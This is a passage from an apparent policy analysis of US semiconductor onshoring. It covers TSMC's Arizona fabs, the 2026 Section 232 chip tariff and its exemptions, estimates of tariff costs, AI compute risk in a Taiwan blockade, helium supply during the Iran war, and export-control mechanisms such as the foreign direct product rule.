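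TSMC's building plans suggest that its Arizona plants are not simply replacing plants in Taiwan. In October 2026 the company had nearly 25 projects under way. It plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, and it has started assessing sites in Texas. Land, power and engineers are limited in Taiwan, so TSMC might not have been able to build all of its foreign capacity there. Some of the Arizona output may therefore add to world supply, though more because of those limits and AI demand than because of subsidies.

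TSMC's total investment also seems hard to change in the short run. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget alone. If even much better sales do not lead to more spending within the year, a modest grant probably won't either.

Subsidies to weaker companies are more likely to create capacity that would not otherwise exist. Rapidus would almost certainly not be trying to make 2 nm chips without the Japanese government's support, and Intel might have cut its American plans further without federal money. But neither company makes leading-edge AI chips in volume yet, so these subsidies are also the least certain to produce usable AI chips. Subsidies to TSMC are fairly sure to support working fabs, but TSMC might have built them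 anyway.

### What American production costs

In 2020, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that building a new fab and running it for ten years would cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to other governments' incentives.

This helps explain why subsidies mostly move capacity rather than add to it. The US tax credit covers building and equipping a fab but not running it, so it probably closes much of a 30% cost gap without making the US cheaper. A company that would earn about the same in Arizona as in Tainan is more willing to put a planned fab in Arizona, but it has no new reason to build an extra one.

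The prices customers pay seem to have risen less than production costs. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost AMD between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. TSMC can absorb some of the extra cost because its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. At that margin, a wafer that sells for $20,000 costs about $6,700 to make. Even if production costs were 50% higher in Arizona, that would add about $3,400, or 17% of the price.

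The extra cost is small for AI chips. Logic wafers made up only about 13% of the production cost of the four big designers' chips in 2025. If every wafer had cost 20% more, that production cost would have risen by less than 3%. The effect on the price of a finished chip would be smaller still, because Nvidia charges several times what the parts cost.

Memory would be more expensive to onshore than logic. HBM made up 60% of production costs, so the same 20% premium would raise those costs by 12%. Onshoring logic has little effect on how much compute a given budget buys, but the effect of onshoring memory may not be small.

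### The tariff of January 2026

On 14 January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and on products containing them, effective the next day (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

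The duty covers only chips within two narrow bands of performance. Officials calculate "total processing performance" by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip falls in the lower band if it scores between 14,000 and 17,500 and its memory speed is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,832, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls in the upper band, which covers scores from 20,800 to 21,100 and memory speeds from 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second. The White House named both chips in its fact sheet.

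The duty does not apply to Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, however the buyer uses them. Their memory runs at 22,000 gigabytes a second, far above both of the speed ranges the duty covers.

Even chips inside the bands are exempt if the importer will use them in a US data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand for AI, enough to power very roughly 100,000 chips, not counting cooling. Six other exemptions cover repairs, research, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add more. A small commercial data centre that fits none of these would have to pay the duty. Importers also cannot reclaim the duty when they re-export a chip, which matters mainly for chips that pass through the United States to China.

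Importers paid the duty on almost none of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao attributes this to the data centre exemption. The narrow bands must also explain much of it, since they exclude the newest AI chips entirely.

A 25% duty on all those imports would have cost about $36 billion in six months, assuming companies still bought the same amount. That is more than all the factory grants the government has awarded under the CHIPS Act. Whether AI chips stay duty-free therefore affects AI companies' costs more than the grants do.

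### Plans for a wider tariff

The January duty was the first phase of a longer plan. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, recommended following it with broader chip tariffs at a "significant" rate after trade talks ended, with tariff relief for companies that invest in American production. He also had to report to President Trump by 1 July on the market for data centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the duty.

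The government had still not published that review by 27 August, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Politico reported the same day that officials were considering tariffs on servers, laptops and games consoles as well as chips. The officials had indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Lutnick favoured letting each company import a duty-free amount linked to its promised US production.

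A few days later Lutnick publicly confirmed the general approach. Companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs and others should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* instead describes the exemption as being for companies that commit to American manufacturing. Under that version, a company could get relief years before its fab makes any chips.

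The deal with Taiwan, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, already works that way. While a Taiwanese company is building new US capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and it pays a reduced rate on anything above that. Once the project is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

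For a fab planned at 30,000 wafers a month, the company could import 75,000 wafers' worth of chips a month duty-free during construction and 45,000 afterwards, when the fab would be making the other 30,000. American customers could still get the same total without paying duty, but more of it would be made in the United States.

This relief could be worth more to TSMC than its grant. At $20,000 a wafer, a 25% duty on 75,000 wafers a month would cost $4.5 billion a year. The threat of a tariff may therefore be a stronger reason to announce an American fab than a subsidy. The relief also rewards ambitious plans, so the government would have to check that companies build what they promise.

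TSMC's allowance might cover everything it sells to American AI companies. If its second to fifth Arizona fabs all counted, at 30,000 wafers a month each, the limit during construction would be 300,000 wafers a month, about twice the world's 3 nm output at the end of 2025. But TSMC does not usually import the chips itself. They arrive inside servers that other companies assemble, often in Mexico, and the published terms are unclear on whether those companies could use TSMC's allowance. If they could not, importers might pay the full duty on AI servers despite TSMC's investment.

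In early December 2026 the January duty and its exemptions were still in force, and the administration had not imposed the wider tariff. On 25 November the US trade representative had determined under a different law, Section 301 of the Trade Act, that 14 economies had unfair policies on manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The separate duties proposed under that law included a 15% rate for Taiwan, but none had taken effect, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

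AI hardware would largely escape these duties too. 안영국 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that the proposal excludes semiconductors and other goods subject to Section 232, as well as IT equipment, which probably includes servers. Interested parties have until 5 January 2027 to comment, so the list could change.

### What a 25% duty would cost

Suppose the government applied a 25% duty to all chips and servers with no exemption for data centres. If they make up 60% of the cost of a data centre, the whole project becomes 15% more expensive:

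0.60 × 25% = 15%

A company with a fixed budget could then build 1 ÷ 1.15 = 87% as much, or 13% less compute. Assume that its purchases would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. The time needed to make up the difference is:

12 months × log 1.15 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 1.8 months

So the duty would put American buyers slightly less than two months behind where they would have been without it. They would stay that far behind as long as the duty lasted, but their compute would grow as fast as before.

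The most prominent estimate of the damage is much more alarming. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that a 25% duty on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of American data centre investment at risk from 2027 to 2031. That is $180 billion a year, or 0.56% of US GDP.

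CCIA's calculation starts much like the one above. It takes computing equipment to be 78% of the cost of a data centre. Its result, a 15.6% tax on construction, implies that the duty would reach about 80% of that equipment:

0.78 × 0.80 × 25% = 15.6%

In CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), the group's original analysis from June, a 15.6% tax leads companies to cancel, delay or relocate about 20% of what they had planned. With fixed budgets, the fall would be only 13.5%, so CCIA assumes that companies would also cut their budgets. That could happen if some projects were barely profitable, but it seems less likely while AI companies are short of chips and are paying large deposits to get them.

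The estimate doubled between June and October mainly because CCIA updated its figures for planned investment. If CCIA kept the 20% assumption, the October figures imply that companies plan to spend about $4.5 trillion over the five years, or $900 billion a year.

The GDP figure also looks too high because CCIA appears to count every dollar of lost investment as a dollar of lost output, but imported servers are not part of US output. If the taxed equipment is all imported and companies cut all spending in proportion, only about 38% of the $180 billion, or $68 billion a year, would be lost domestic spending. Relocated and delayed projects are also not lost to the world, unlike cancelled ones.

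CCIA has an interest in a high number because it is lobbying to keep the data centre exemption, extend it to sites below 100 megawatts and apply it to any Section 301 duties. Its objection to the Section 301 approach is still a good one, because a tariff meant to deal with excess capacity makes little sense for AI chips, which are in shortage.

CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of the build-out, though CSIS does not expect the administration to go that far. CSIS had earlier estimated that a 100% tariff would raise AI server prices by up to 75%. If the effect is proportional to the tariff rate, a 25% tariff would raise server prices by up to 19%, and the cost of the data centre in the example by about 11% rather than 15%.

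*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models how a 25% tariff would affect the whole economy. It estimates that GDP growth would be 0.19% lower in the first year and that the cumulative loss over ten years would be $1.6 trillion. Much of this loss would come from slower productivity growth in businesses that buy less technology, so we can infer little from the figure about the number of AI chips.

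### Why the chips would go elsewhere

If American companies bought fewer chips, fabs and HBM lines would still run at full capacity, and their owners would sell the output to someone else. The two-month delay is calculated as if the chips American companies didn't buy would disappear.

Take some invented numbers. The world makes 10 million AI chips a year, of which American data centres buy 7 million and everyone else buys 3 million. All buyers have fixed budgets and spend 60% of them on chips and servers. At the old price, a 25% US duty would cut American purchases to 6.1 million and leave 0.9 million chips unsold. Sellers would then lower their price until buyers took them all. If p is the new price before duty, as a fraction of the old one, then:

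7 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.25 × p) + 3 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × p) = 10

The solution is p ≈ 0.86. American companies would pay about 7% more, including the duty, and buy 6.7 million chips. Foreign buyers would pay 14% less and buy 3.3 million. World compute would not change, but nearly 300,000 chips would go to foreign buyers instead of American companies.

| Assumption | Change in US purchases | Growth lost in the US |
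|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets, unchanged chip price | −13% | 1.8 months |
| CCIA's 20% cut in building | −20% | 2.9 months |
| Fixed world supply, lower chip price | −4% | 0.5 months |

In practice, sellers with long waiting lists might keep their prices and offer the chips to the next customer, who might be in Europe, the Gulf or the United States. The American loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 13%, depending on where the waiting customers were. Many of the foreign buyers would be American cloud companies building abroad to avoid the duty, so the location of compute would change more than its ownership.

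If electricity becomes the main constraint in the United States, as Morgan Stanley expects by 2028, the duty may have even less effect there, because companies that can power only a limited number of chips might pay it and buy as many as before.

Tariffs could reduce world chip supply over several years by lowering the price chipmakers receive, which would give them less reason to expand. The effect would probably be small while TSMC and SK Hynix are making such large profits.

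Tariffs on chipmaking equipment would be more damaging, and the January plan allows for them. The United States has to import EUV machines from the Netherlands, so a duty would raise the cost of the fabs the government is subsidising. With the 35% tax credit, a $100 million machine costs a chipmaker $65 million. A 25% duty would raise that to about $81 million, even if the credit also covered the duty.

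## How much does onshoring reduce the risk of losing AI hardware?

A fab that adds nothing to the world's compute in a normal year can still be worth having if it keeps running when other fabs stop. American plants could keep running through an earthquake in Taiwan or a shortage of gas from the Persian Gulf. A blockade of Taiwan is a bigger danger, and so far onshoring does little to protect the supply of AI chips against it, because there would be almost nowhere to package the logic dies made in Arizona.

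### Which plants each threat would stop

| Threat | What would stop | What US plants could do |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | most leading-edge logic, nearly all CoWoS packaging and many HBM base dies | make logic dies and DRAM wafers while parts and materials last |
| Earthquake in Taiwan | fabs and packaging plants near the epicentre | run normally and send dies to packaging plants that still work |
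| Loss of Gulf gas or helium | Asian fabs, if they run out | run normally on American gas and helium |
| A supplier country's export ban | any plant in a targeted country that needs the input | run until stocks are gone |

Kannan and Feldgoise (2022) point out in *After the CHIPS Act* that policymakers often say "manufacturing" when they mean only fabs. They argue that chip production can continue through a crisis in East Asia only if there are enough fabs and enough packaging and testing capacity outside the affected area. Companies would also have to change their orders quickly, and shipping would have to adapt.

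Onshoring helps most with earthquakes. Taiwan and Japan both lie on the seismic belt around the Pacific, but one earthquake would damage only some of Taiwan's plants and probably wouldn't close its ports for long. Plants in Arizona could keep sending dies to the packaging plants that still worked. However, losing a few packaging lines could delay AI chip production worldwide. In the research on natural disasters that Akimitsu reviews, customers lose most when the damaged supplier makes something specific and hard to replace, as is the case with CoWoS.

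### Estimates of the damage from a Taiwan crisis

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated what several possible crises would cost the world economy in their first year. It worked out what share of its chips each industry would lose and cut that industry's output by the same share, because a factory can't finish a car or a server without its chips. It also modelled lost trade and falling financial markets.

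Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives a lower estimate for a blockade. Older figures come from a confidential study that McKinsey did for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that The New York Times obtained the study.

| Estimate | Scenario | World output | US output | Chinese output |
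|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | US–China war over Taiwan | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics | year-long blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics | more tension, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |
| Vision of Humanity | blockade | −2.8% | not given | −7% |
| McKinsey | loss of Taiwan's chips | not given | −11% | −16% |

The war would cost about $10.6 trillion. Bloomberg Economics considers more tension the most likely of its scenarios and thinks war is probably not imminent. It made the blockade last a year to keep the scenarios comparable, but expects a real one to end much sooner. The two blockade estimates differ by a factor of almost two, so none of these numbers is very precise.

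AI chip production would fall more than economic output as a whole. In the blockade scenario, the world loses 62% of its capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, and production of advanced electronics falls by 60%. AI chip production would fall much further because TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, nearly all of it in Taiwan.

Bloomberg Economics expects existing stocks of chips to run out within weeks, while McKinsey found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough for several months. If Taiwan's fabs stood idle during the blockade, they could need months more to restart exports.

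There is much less research on what would happen to AI compute. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the results of a strategy game about AI development. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions against Taiwan, and China invaded and seized TSMC's plants. Western AI companies then fell well behind because they could get chips only from plants outside Taiwan. These games show how informed people think a crisis might go, but the rules largely determine how much each side loses.

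*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because the West relies on it for its best chips. That claim depends on how many chips China can make for itself by the time of an invasion.

### A year without Taiwan

Suppose Taiwan exports nothing for a year. Plants elsewhere can still do 20% of the world's leading-edge logic, 5% of its advanced packaging and all of its HBM. The logic share is roughly what Arizona and other foreign fabs might reach by 2030. The packaging share is closer to today's, so the example describes a world that has moved logic out of Taiwan before packaging. By the smallest-input rule, the share of AI chip output that survives is:

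min(20%, 5%, 100%) = 5%

The next step is to compare this with the compute already installed. Sales of AI compute have been doubling about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If they had always grown at that rate, all the compute ever sold would equal about 13 months of sales at the current rate. A year of production at a fixed fraction of that rate therefore adds:

growth in installed compute = surviving share × ln 2.5 ≈ surviving share × 0.92

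| Logic | Packaging | HBM | Surviving chip output | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | all, and still rising | 150% (2.5-fold) |
| 20% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 18% |

Doubling the surviving logic does not increase growth. Raising packaging to 20% lifts growth from 5% to 18%, which is still far below normal. At the usual pace, AI companies would add 5% in less than three weeks and 18% in a little over two months, so the extra packaging would recover about seven weeks of the lost year.

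The calculation assumes that no chips wear out or are retired and that the surviving plants keep producing at their starting rate. If those plants could expand as fast as the industry normally does, installed compute would grow by 7.5% if 5% of packaging capacity survived and by 30% if 20% survived. If owners retired even 5% of their chips during the year, installed compute would barely grow in the case where 5% of packaging capacity survived.

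Assuming that all HBM survives is optimistic, because TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4 and Micron does some of its HBM packaging in Taiwan. But Samsung makes its own base dies and has about a fifth of the HBM market, roughly enough for even the 20% case. A wider war would be worse. Bloomberg Economics assumes that fighting would also disrupt ports in Japan and South Korea, and no plant in America yet makes HBM from start to finish. HBM is light enough to export by air, if planes can still reach South Korea.

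Even in this scenario, AI companies could keep running the chips they already had, whereas an oil embargo soon leaves cars without fuel. But the companies would have to stop expanding and choose between serving customers and training new models.

Dies made in Arizona cannot be packaged there in volume until new plants open. Amkor's is due in 2028 and TSMC's by 2029. A crisis over Taiwan could come sooner. Mickle reports that American intelligence chiefs told the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm in July 2023 that China might move on Taiwan in 2027, though many defence planners doubt that date. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, argues that a war or blockade could come before transformative AI.

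### Did the war with Iran disrupt Asian fabs?

The 2026 war with Iran cut off much of Asia's usual gas and helium, but there is no sign that it stopped a major fab. After the war began on 28 February, ships mostly stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. That disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

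Helium was potentially a bigger problem. Fabs use it to cool wafers, and it has no good substitute. TrendForce (2026) reported that the shutdown of Qatar's main gas complex had removed 27% to 30% of the world's helium supply, and that spot prices had risen by 40% to 100% within weeks.

Asian chipmakers were badly exposed to a loss of helium from Qatar. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got two-thirds of its imported helium from Qatar, according to Tom's Hardware.

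Ten weeks into the war, however, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production. TSMC recycles 80% to 90% of its helium and keeps large stocks. GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point.

Asian buyers also found new suppliers. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Taiwan's energy supply was stable that month, although the government started planning for winter earlier than usual (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). In October TSMC raised its sales forecast, which it would have been unlikely to do if its fabs were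 running out of gas.

CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) reported in October that the world was still short of helium, and VnExpress' *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (2026) said the shortage still threatened chip production. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* said Qatar could need years to rebuild its damaged helium lines.

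American plants would have had an advantage if the shortage had been worse. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and Intel and Micron get most of their helium from American sources. Moving a fab from Taiwan to Japan would give less protection, because Japan also imports its gas.

A blockade of Taiwan would be much harder to survive, because it could stop gas shipments from every country. Gas generates about half of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and had 11 days of gas in stock in February 2026, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*. In July Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an energy cut-off could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry said the country's chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

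The government could give fabs priority access to electricity. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's total in 2024, so coal and renewable power could in principle keep it running for a while after the gas ran out, but the finished chips still could not leave the island.

### Why a cheap input can stop a fab

Akimitsu's point about gallium, that losing it matters more than paying more for it, applies to helium too, because both are a tiny share of costs. Let p be an input's price, x the amount that goes into one unit of the product, and C the cost of making that unit. The input's share of the cost is:

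θ = p × x ÷ C

When an input's price rises by a small percentage, the product's cost rises by θ times that percentage, where θ is the input's share of the product's cost. Epoch AI puts TSMC's 2024 electricity bill at about $3 billion, or less than 3% of its revenue, so doubling power prices would have cost TSMC less than another 3% of revenue. By contrast, doubling the price of HBM would raise the production cost of an AI chip by about 60%.

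For gallium, θ is close to zero but x is not, so a plant that needs gallium can ignore its price but would still be harmed if the supply were cut off.

A chipmaker can pay almost any price for an input that makes up a tiny part of its costs, so it can outbid most other users in a shortage. This is probably one reason TSMC kept running after the world lost more than a quarter of its helium supply. High prices alone will rarely stop a fab. The serious cases are a blockade, the failure of a sole supplier, or an export ban that prevents purchases at any price.

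### What American plants still need from abroad

A fab can't run for long without outside supplies. Chipmaking can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

If the Dutch company ASML stopped exporting EUV machines, American fabs could probably keep using the machines they already had until they needed parts or specialist repairs, but new leading-edge fabs could not open.

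Chip fabs also depend heavily on Japan for materials. In 2022, Kannan and Feldgoise estimated that Japanese companies held 56% of the market for blank wafers and 90% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. The main suppliers include Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. An earthquake in Japan that disrupted these suppliers could therefore halt production at a fab in Arizona.

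TSMC's American plants also depend on Taiwan. More than 300 companies there cover every stage from design to testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, and this network is hard to copy. TSMC also relies on engineers in Taiwan to help solve problems at its overseas plants. In a war, China might cut Taiwan's undersea cables, which could stop even remote advice. The Arizona plants could keep running their existing processes, but they would struggle to replace Taiwanese spare parts or introduce new processes.

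Onshoring can worsen the risk from China's control of gallium. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The ban did not cover Taiwan, so moving a plant from Taiwan to Arizona would have exposed it to the ban. The logic dies and memory in AI chips are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would probably affect the power electronics and lasers around them first.

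China sometimes restricts exports to protect its own supply rather than to target a rival. It temporarily banned helium exports for this reason in July 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *China's temporary helium export ban*. Friendly countries might do the same in an emergency.

### Stockpiles, allied plants and second suppliers

Stockpiling works well for some materials. The world produces only about 909 tonnes of gallium a year, which would take up roughly 150 cubic metres, about the volume of a small flat. Photoresist and liquid helium are harder to store, because photoresist deteriorates and helium slowly boils off. Governments could also pay for new sources of gallium, which, like stockpiling, doesn't require a fab. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc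 processing could yield five times current gallium output.

Finished AI chips are a poor choice for a stockpile. While chips are scarce, every chip in storage is one that an AI company can't use. A stockpile would also soon become too small. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a stock equal to three months of today's sales would cover only about five weeks of sales a year from now.

Plants in allied countries can be cheaper or quicker to build than American ones. Japan has a memory plant with an experienced workforce in Hiroshima, and South Korea makes most of the world's HBM. CNAS sees a role for Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to coordinate chip supply chains among allies. Plants in these countries would help in a blockade limited to Taiwan, but less in a regional war. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cut South Korea's output by 23% and Japan's by 14.7%, partly because of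 disrupted shipping. Plants in Europe would be further from the fighting, but TSMC's €10 billion Dresden project with three European chip companies is not meant for leading-edge AI chips.

A second supplier protects against problems that a second TSMC site does not, such as the loss of TSMC's engineers. But customers can't switch quickly. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that a company changing chips may have to alter and recertify its software. An AI chip designer would also have to adapt its design to the new manufacturer's process. Other manufacturers have little spare capacity, so in a crisis a second supplier mainly helps companies that already buy from it.

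Few companies have wanted to pay for that insurance. After the 2023 intelligence briefing, the four companies placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, according to Mickle's sources. Intel and Samsung lacked customers for their planned fabs, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey says executives reason that a disruption that hurt their company would hurt everyone else too.

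That attitude makes some commercial sense, because paying more for safer chips gives a company little advantage if a crisis hits all its competitors equally. But the whole economy suffers when every company reasons this way, which is a good argument for governments to pay for some of the protection. The calculation for a year without Taiwan suggests that they should fund packaging before another logic fab.

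### Would moving fabs make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

Some people worry that onshoring will weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". In this view, China hesitates to attack because a war would cut off chips its economy needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island that makes its chips. Michigan Public's *Taiwanese chip giant's investments in U.S. stir 'silicon shield' security worries* (2025) reports that TSMC's pledge of another $100 billion for Arizona in March 2025 stirred these worries. Modern Diplomacy's *The 'Silicon Drain'* (2025) argues that America is now acquiring Taiwan's expertise as well as its chips, which puts the shield at risk.

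The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) doubts that chips matter so much to Beijing. China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and would want it just as much if it were poor. If China's leaders decide to use force, they will already have accepted the economic damage. On this view, moving fabs out of Taiwan would do little to encourage an attack, though it could still affect how far America would go to defend the island.

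Ketagalan Media (2026) argues that building fabs in America need not reduce Taiwan's influence, because close ties between the two countries' chip industries give America more reason to prevent a disruption. This is plausible while the Arizona plants need Taiwanese packaging and engineers, but the same dependencies mean the plants offer little protection against a blockade. As the American plants become more independent, they protect AI companies better but also reduce America's need for Taiwan.

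Concentrating chip production in Taiwan might even attract an attack. In the strategy games, China sometimes invaded to take TSMC's compute, or at least to deny it to others. If real leaders came to think about AI this way, moving some production elsewhere could make an invasion less tempting. Taiwan's importance also gives other countries a reason to look for alternatives, as Ketagalan Media acknowledges, so keeping every fab in Taiwan would not preserve the silicon shield forever.

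Taiwan's "silicon shield" probably won't change much this decade. If Arizona makes about 15% of TSMC's wafers at 3 nm and below in 2030, the United States will still rely heavily on Taiwan. Taiwan's government also has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first, Mickle reports.

Even a small effect on deterrence could matter, because the protection from onshoring is also small. In the example above, raising packaging from 5% to 20% reduces the compute lost in a year without Taiwan from about 145% of the starting stock to 132%. If the move also raised the chance of such a year from 10% to 11%, the expected loss would stay about the same. Nobody can estimate the chance of a blockade precisely enough to detect such a change. With 80% of every stage outside Taiwan, the loss would fall to about 77% of the starting stock, and the chance of a blockade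 would have to nearly double to cancel the benefit.

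## Does making chips at home change who can control them?

The United States can already block the sale of almost any leading AI chip, including one that never passes through America. Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona therefore adds little to its power to keep chips from a buyer. The move does more to help the United States secure chips for itself, because Taiwan could no longer hold back a chip that TSMC both made and packaged in Arizona. American officials could also inspect the factory more easily, but the hardest thing to find out is what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory.

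### Five legal grounds for control

A government needs some legal connection to a chip before it can control it. It can claim one on five grounds:

| Legal ground | What the government can do | If production moves from Taiwan to Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Production on its territory | inspect the plant, close it or set its priorities | passes from Taiwan to the US |
| Export from its territory | require a licence and hold shipments at the border | passes from Taiwan to the US |
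| Its technology in the product | require a licence for foreign goods made with its designs, software or tools | the US already has this power |
| Its companies as sellers | forbid a company to sell | the US still has Nvidia, and Taiwan still has TSMC's parent company |
| Use in a data centre | decide who may use the chips | no change |

Only the first two depend on where the factory is. The last normally belongs to the country where the data centre is, but since November 2026 the United States has also claimed it over data centres abroad.

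The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US export controls. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a company has duties under the regulations only if its product or activity is "subject to" them. Anything physically in the United States is subject to the regulations, so a chip made in Arizona is covered automatically. A chip made in Taiwan is usually covered through the foreign direct product rule.

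### How the foreign direct product rule works

The foreign-direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods that companies make abroad with American technology or tools. It has separate versions for Russia, Iran, supercomputers and certain named companies. The steps below come from the version for AI chips, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024).

1. **Is the product an advanced chip?** BIS sets performance thresholds in its control list. The rule also covers computers that contain such chips, and some of the technology for making them.
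2. **Did American technology help to make it?** A chip can meet this test in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of listed technology or software for electronics, computers or telecommunications. Or it may come from a plant whose equipment is itself the direct product of such technology.
3. **Is it going somewhere the rule covers?** The 2024 text listed certain countries, plus any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operates. The seller must have "knowledge" of the destination, which includes being aware that it is very likely.
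4. **Does this sale need a licence?** A chip that passes the first three tests is subject to US rules, but the seller must then check the chip, destination, buyer and use. Many sales need no licence.

The third test is now much easier to meet. BIS extended it to the whole world in January 2025 as part of a wider set of rules. BIS never enforced those rules and formally withdrew them in November 2026. However, it kept the test's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

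The second test is broad because a single machine can be enough. The equipment only has to be a "major component" of the plant, meaning essential to production, and testing equipment counts. An earlier BIS version of the rule defines production as every stage from product engineering to assembly, inspection and quality assurance, so American tools in a packaging plant can also bring a chip under the rule.

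A Rubin chip from Taiwan would meet the test in more than one way, because Nvidia designs it in California and TSMC makes it with American tools. A chip from a Taiwanese or Korean designer would probably meet it because of the tools alone.

The rule has weaknesses that control over a domestic factory does not. It stops applying to a plant that replaces all its American tools and software, though no leading-edge manufacturer outside China seems close to doing that. It also depends on foreign companies choosing to comply. TSMC has good reason to comply, because it could not run its fabs for long without American equipment and most of its largest customers are American. A company with less to lose might ignore the rule, and the United States could not send agents to seize its inventory. Domestic production would therefore help the United States keep some control if the rule failed, and it would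 matter more if American toolmakers lost their lead.

### One chip by two routes

Take a chip that Nvidia designs in California and fits with Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Malaysian company buys it for a data centre in Malaysia. These governments could stop it at each step:

| Step | Made and packaged in Taiwan | Made and packaged in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Design | US | US |
| Machines and materials for the fab | US, Netherlands, Japan | US, Netherlands, Japan |
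| HBM | South Korea, US, and Taiwan if TSMC makes the base die | South Korea, US, and Taiwan if TSMC makes the base die |
| Making the logic dies | Taiwan, US | US, and Taiwan indirectly |
| Packaging | Taiwan, US | US |
| Shipping to Malaysia | Taiwan, US | US |
| Running the chip | Malaysia, US | Malaysia, US |

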